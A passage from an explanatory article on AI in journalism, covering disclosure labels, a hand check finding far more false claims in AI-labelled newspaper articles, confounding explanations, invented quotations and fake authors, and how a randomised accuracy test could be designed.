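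If every use of AI were labeled, almost every story would carry a label, because most journalists use some AI tool, if only for transcription. Readers could not easily tell an AI-written story from one whose reporter used AI only to transcribe an interview. Research on privacy notices suggests that people also stop paying attention when they get too much information of this kind.

Disclosure may also hurt some writers more than others. One study in the review had people and language models rate identical articles with and without an AI disclosure. Both gave lower ratings when the disclosure was there, but the models lowered their ratings more for writers from some racial or gender groups than for others. That could become a problem if software helps choose which articles people see.

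This supports more specific disclosure and doesn't justify hiding that a model wrote an article. Poynter recommends explaining how the journalist used AI and how a person checked the result for errors and bias. CNTI suggests that journalists say which tool they used, what they used it for, and whether they stand by the work. It would put routine uses such as transcription and spellchecking on a separate policy page, but explain AI-generated or manipulated images and video every time.

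For the pool story, the reporter could write, "I used ChatGPT to reword the paragraph on the pool's history. I checked it against my notes and stand by it." If the model had written the whole draft, she could say that instead and list the meeting recording, the budget and the people she interviewed. Either note would fit under the byline, in print and online.

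## Are AI-written articles less accurate?

Articles labelled AI-generated in American newspapers in the summer of 2025 contained mistakes far more often than those labelled human-written. Russell and colleagues checked 100 of each and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. The gap is too large to be luck, but the check can't show how much of it came from the language models and how much from the newspapers that relied on them.

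### Two hundred articles checked by hand

The researchers counted what they call hallucinations, meaning text that reads fluently but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to its source. They used the word for mistakes in both groups. A single false claim was enough for an article to count, so one wrong date counted as much as a page of invented quotations. The table shows four of their examples, all from articles labelled AI-generated.

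| Newspaper | Published claim | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LA Sentinel | 52% of adult women in the US are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme | The share is 19% |
| Santa Fe Reporter | A programme in the federal reconciliation bill expires in June 2030 | It expires in 2027 |
| Suncoast News | Quotations from a board of commissioners meeting | Most aren't in the transcript in those words |
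| The Advocate-Messenger | The Advocate-Messenger itself comes out in print five days a week | It prints twice a week |

The Suncoast News mistake could easily happen in the swimming pool story. Suppose a councillor says, "Look, we just haven't got the money, not this year," and the model turns this into the quote, "The town cannot afford these repairs at this time." The meaning is about right, but the words aren't hers. A reporter relying on memory might not notice, but a search of the transcript would reveal the problem in seconds.

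Some errors in the AI group may not have come from a model. The Medicaid sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like somebody speaking, so the newspaper may have repeated a speaker's mistake, as a reporter writing by hand could have done. The same article called Donald Trump a former president in 2025, which looks more like a model relying on old training data.

The researchers reviewed the articles themselves, and they don't describe hiding Pangram's labels during the review or matching the two groups by newspaper or topic. A reviewer who knows that a model probably wrote an article may look harder for mistakes. But if both groups had errors in 41 articles, the reviewers would have had to overlook errors in 36 of them in the human-written group. That seems unlikely, though a milder bias could have widened the gap.

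Some human-written articles may also be harder to check. If a reporter interviews a swimmer and gets her age wrong, reviewers would have no public document to check it against. A model's summary of a budget or a meeting is easier to compare with its source. If the AI-generated articles relied more on public material, the reviewers would have found a larger share of their mistakes.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the two kinds of article were equally likely to contain errors, a difference this large would occur about twice in a billion tries, by the researchers' calculation. The ratio of 8.2 (41 ÷ 5) is much less certain, because it depends on only five human-written articles. With seven it would have been 5.9, and with three, 13.7. A standard 95% interval for the ratio is

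8.2 × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(1/41 − 1/100 + 1/5 − 1/100) ≈ 0.45

or about 3.4 to 20.

Longer articles have more chances to go wrong, but length can't explain much of the gap either. If each claim has the same small chance q of being false, an article with k claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

For an article with 20 claims, a q of 0.26% gives the human group's 5%. With the same q, an article would need about 206 claims to reach 41%.

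### How much of the gap comes from the models?

Newspapers that publish AI text may be careless in other ways. A paper with nobody to check its articles may publish more mistakes, whoever writes them, and may also be more tempted to use a chatbot. AI-written articles would then look less accurate in the comparison even if models and reporters made errors equally often.

This explanation can account for only a limited difference in error rates. Suppose using AI made no difference to accuracy, and newspapers without proper checks supplied a share a of the AI-generated articles and a share b of the human-written ones. The ratio of the two error rates could then be at most a ÷ b, and it would reach that only if all the other newspapers published no mistakes. For the ratio to be 8.2, newspapers without checks could have supplied at most 12 of the 100 human-written articles, even if they supplied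 every AI-generated one.

Newspaper size can't meet that condition. In the wider study, about 77% of the articles with known circulation came from papers that print 50,000 copies or fewer, so small papers must have supplied most of the human-written articles too, unless the researchers chose those in an unusual way. A few very careless outlets could explain more, since a minority of small papers published much of the AI text. Matching each AI-generated article with a human-written one from the same newspaper would have removed most of this doubt.

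Even then, the check would measure the newsroom's editing as well as the model's accuracy. A false sentence reaches readers only if the reporter and the editor both miss it, so the 41% combines the models' mistakes with the newsrooms' failure to catch them. The rate could be much lower at Cleveland.com, where reporters check what the AI rewrite desk produces from their notes, than at a paper that publishes a chatbot's first draft.

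Human-written articles with errors would still outnumber AI-generated ones, despite their lower error rate, because far more articles are written by people. Among 1,000 articles with the wider study's mix, about 52 would be labelled AI-generated and 909 human-written. At the error rates found in the check, 21 of the AI-generated articles and 45 of the human-written ones would contain an error. Leaving out the other 40 or so articles, which are mixed and which the researchers didn't check, an editor who checked only the AI-generated articles would miss about two-thirds of the articles with errors.

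An article can also avoid errors by making few claims that anyone could check. Russell and colleagues compared older and newer work by some of the veteran reporters they followed. In 2019, one reporter wrote about California's shrinking Salton Sea and cited what a named water manager had said at a meeting on 30 April. A later article under the same byline, which Pangram flagged, described an effort to reverse "decades of ecological damage". The later passage contains less information for a fact-checker to verify or a reader to learn from. These are selected excerpts, so they don't show how common this difference is.

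### Invented quotations and invented people

Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a running list for Press Gazette of AI mistakes in news publications. In one case, the New York Times published an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The Suncoast News mistake was similar, but there the words came from a rewritten transcript.

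The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist. Staff suspected nothing until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. An invoice also exposed "Margaux Blanchard", a purported freelancer who had written for WIRED. In both cases the clue came from the billing rather than the writing, which suggests that an unpaid column by an invented author could go unnoticed for much longer.

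Other cases on the list involve broken rules, with no mention of false claims, so every fact in those articles could have been correct. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which its policy forbids. The Sydney Morning Herald took down an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it.

A list of scandals also can't provide an error rate, because it leaves out both the AI-written articles that caused no trouble and the mistakes that reporters made without AI. Fake authors at well-known publications make news, but a wrong expiry date in a local paper usually doesn't. The Maryland examples may therefore be a better guide to everyday errors, and the tracker to the most embarrassing ones.

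Invented quotations are hard to find with a detector. Russell and colleagues ran long quotations through Pangram separately from the articles around them. Among articles with at least one long quotation, Pangram flagged a quotation in 23.9% of those with AI text and 3.4% of those labelled human-written. But a flagged quotation may be genuine, as when a source sends the newspaper a statement that a chatbot wrote, and a reporter may make up a quotation that Pangram doesn't flag. Checking whether a quotation is real requires the speaker or a recording.

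Of the 1,376 articles with a flagged quotation, 973 were otherwise labelled human-written. Some of the five errors in the Maryland team's human-written group could therefore also have come from AI, through a source's statement or a reporter's research. If so, the comparison understates how often AI leads to published mistakes.

### Good writing and accurate reporting

Ingram praised RuntimeWire's Black Hat story for its writing and for useful facts he hadn't read elsewhere. He doesn't describe checking those facts against the talk, although they most need checking because no other article he had read confirmed them.

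A judgement of quality and an accuracy check can give opposite results. Suppose one article about the pool is clear and well organised but puts the repair bill at $2.4 million, when the budgeted figure is $1.4 million, and another is dull but correct. A reader who hasn't seen the budget will probably prefer the first article, even though a fact-checker would reject it.

Graders could compare pairs of unnamed articles about the same news, one from an AI newsroom and one from a rival. Neither side would get easier topics, and a famous name couldn't sway the graders. But they would still need the court filings, transcripts and announcements behind the articles to judge accuracy well.

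Comparing the two articles with each other would catch some mistakes but miss any that appear in both. Ingram reports that Citybiz, an apparently AI-powered site, published its own version of RuntimeWire's Black Hat story. If the original had contained a wrong name, the copy could have repeated it, and a grader might have concluded that the name was right because the articles matched.

Ryan Merket, RuntimeWire's founder, told Gizmodo that the same system drafted and fact-checked the Black Hat story. Such a check can catch a sentence that departs from the transcript, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in the transcript itself, which came from live captions. If a number in the captions was wrong, it could have ended up in the draft and passed the check.

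### What a newer test would need

The 41% comes from articles published between June and September 2025, and both the models and the ways newsrooms use them have changed since then. Newer models probably invent fewer facts, but editors who rarely find mistakes may check drafts less carefully, so published errors may not fall as much. The 41% rate also may not hold for RuntimeWire's 144 flagged articles, which may come from different kinds of outlet and probably include some mixed text.

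Newsroom rules don't show whether AI-written articles are less accurate. One policy in the Maryland sample already required journalists to verify AI-generated content before using it. The Dissent, an AI newsroom that covers San Francisco, promises a record with each story of who wrote it, who reviewed it and what it was based on. But its writers and editors are all AI agents with names, and according to Ingram's summary of WIRED's reporting, the site doesn't link to its sources, so a reader would have to find the original documents herself to check a claim.

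A fair test would choose at random whether a reporter or a model drafts each story, using the same recordings and documents either way. After the newsroom's normal editing, fact-checkers would compare the stories with the source material without knowing which ones a model drafted. Random assignment would spread careless newspapers and easy topics across both groups, so any difference beyond chance would come from the method of drafting. The test might need many more articles than the Maryland check. If 5% of the reporters' stories and 10% of the model's contained an error, the test would need about 430 stories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

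The fact-checkers would also have to look for more than false statements. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend support to conspiracy theories. Those audits tested chatbots' answers, not published articles, but a news story can fail in the same way. For example, an article could correctly report that the council voted five to two to close the pool but leave out that it will reopen after the repairs. Families would then think the pool had closed for good, even though every statement in the article was true.
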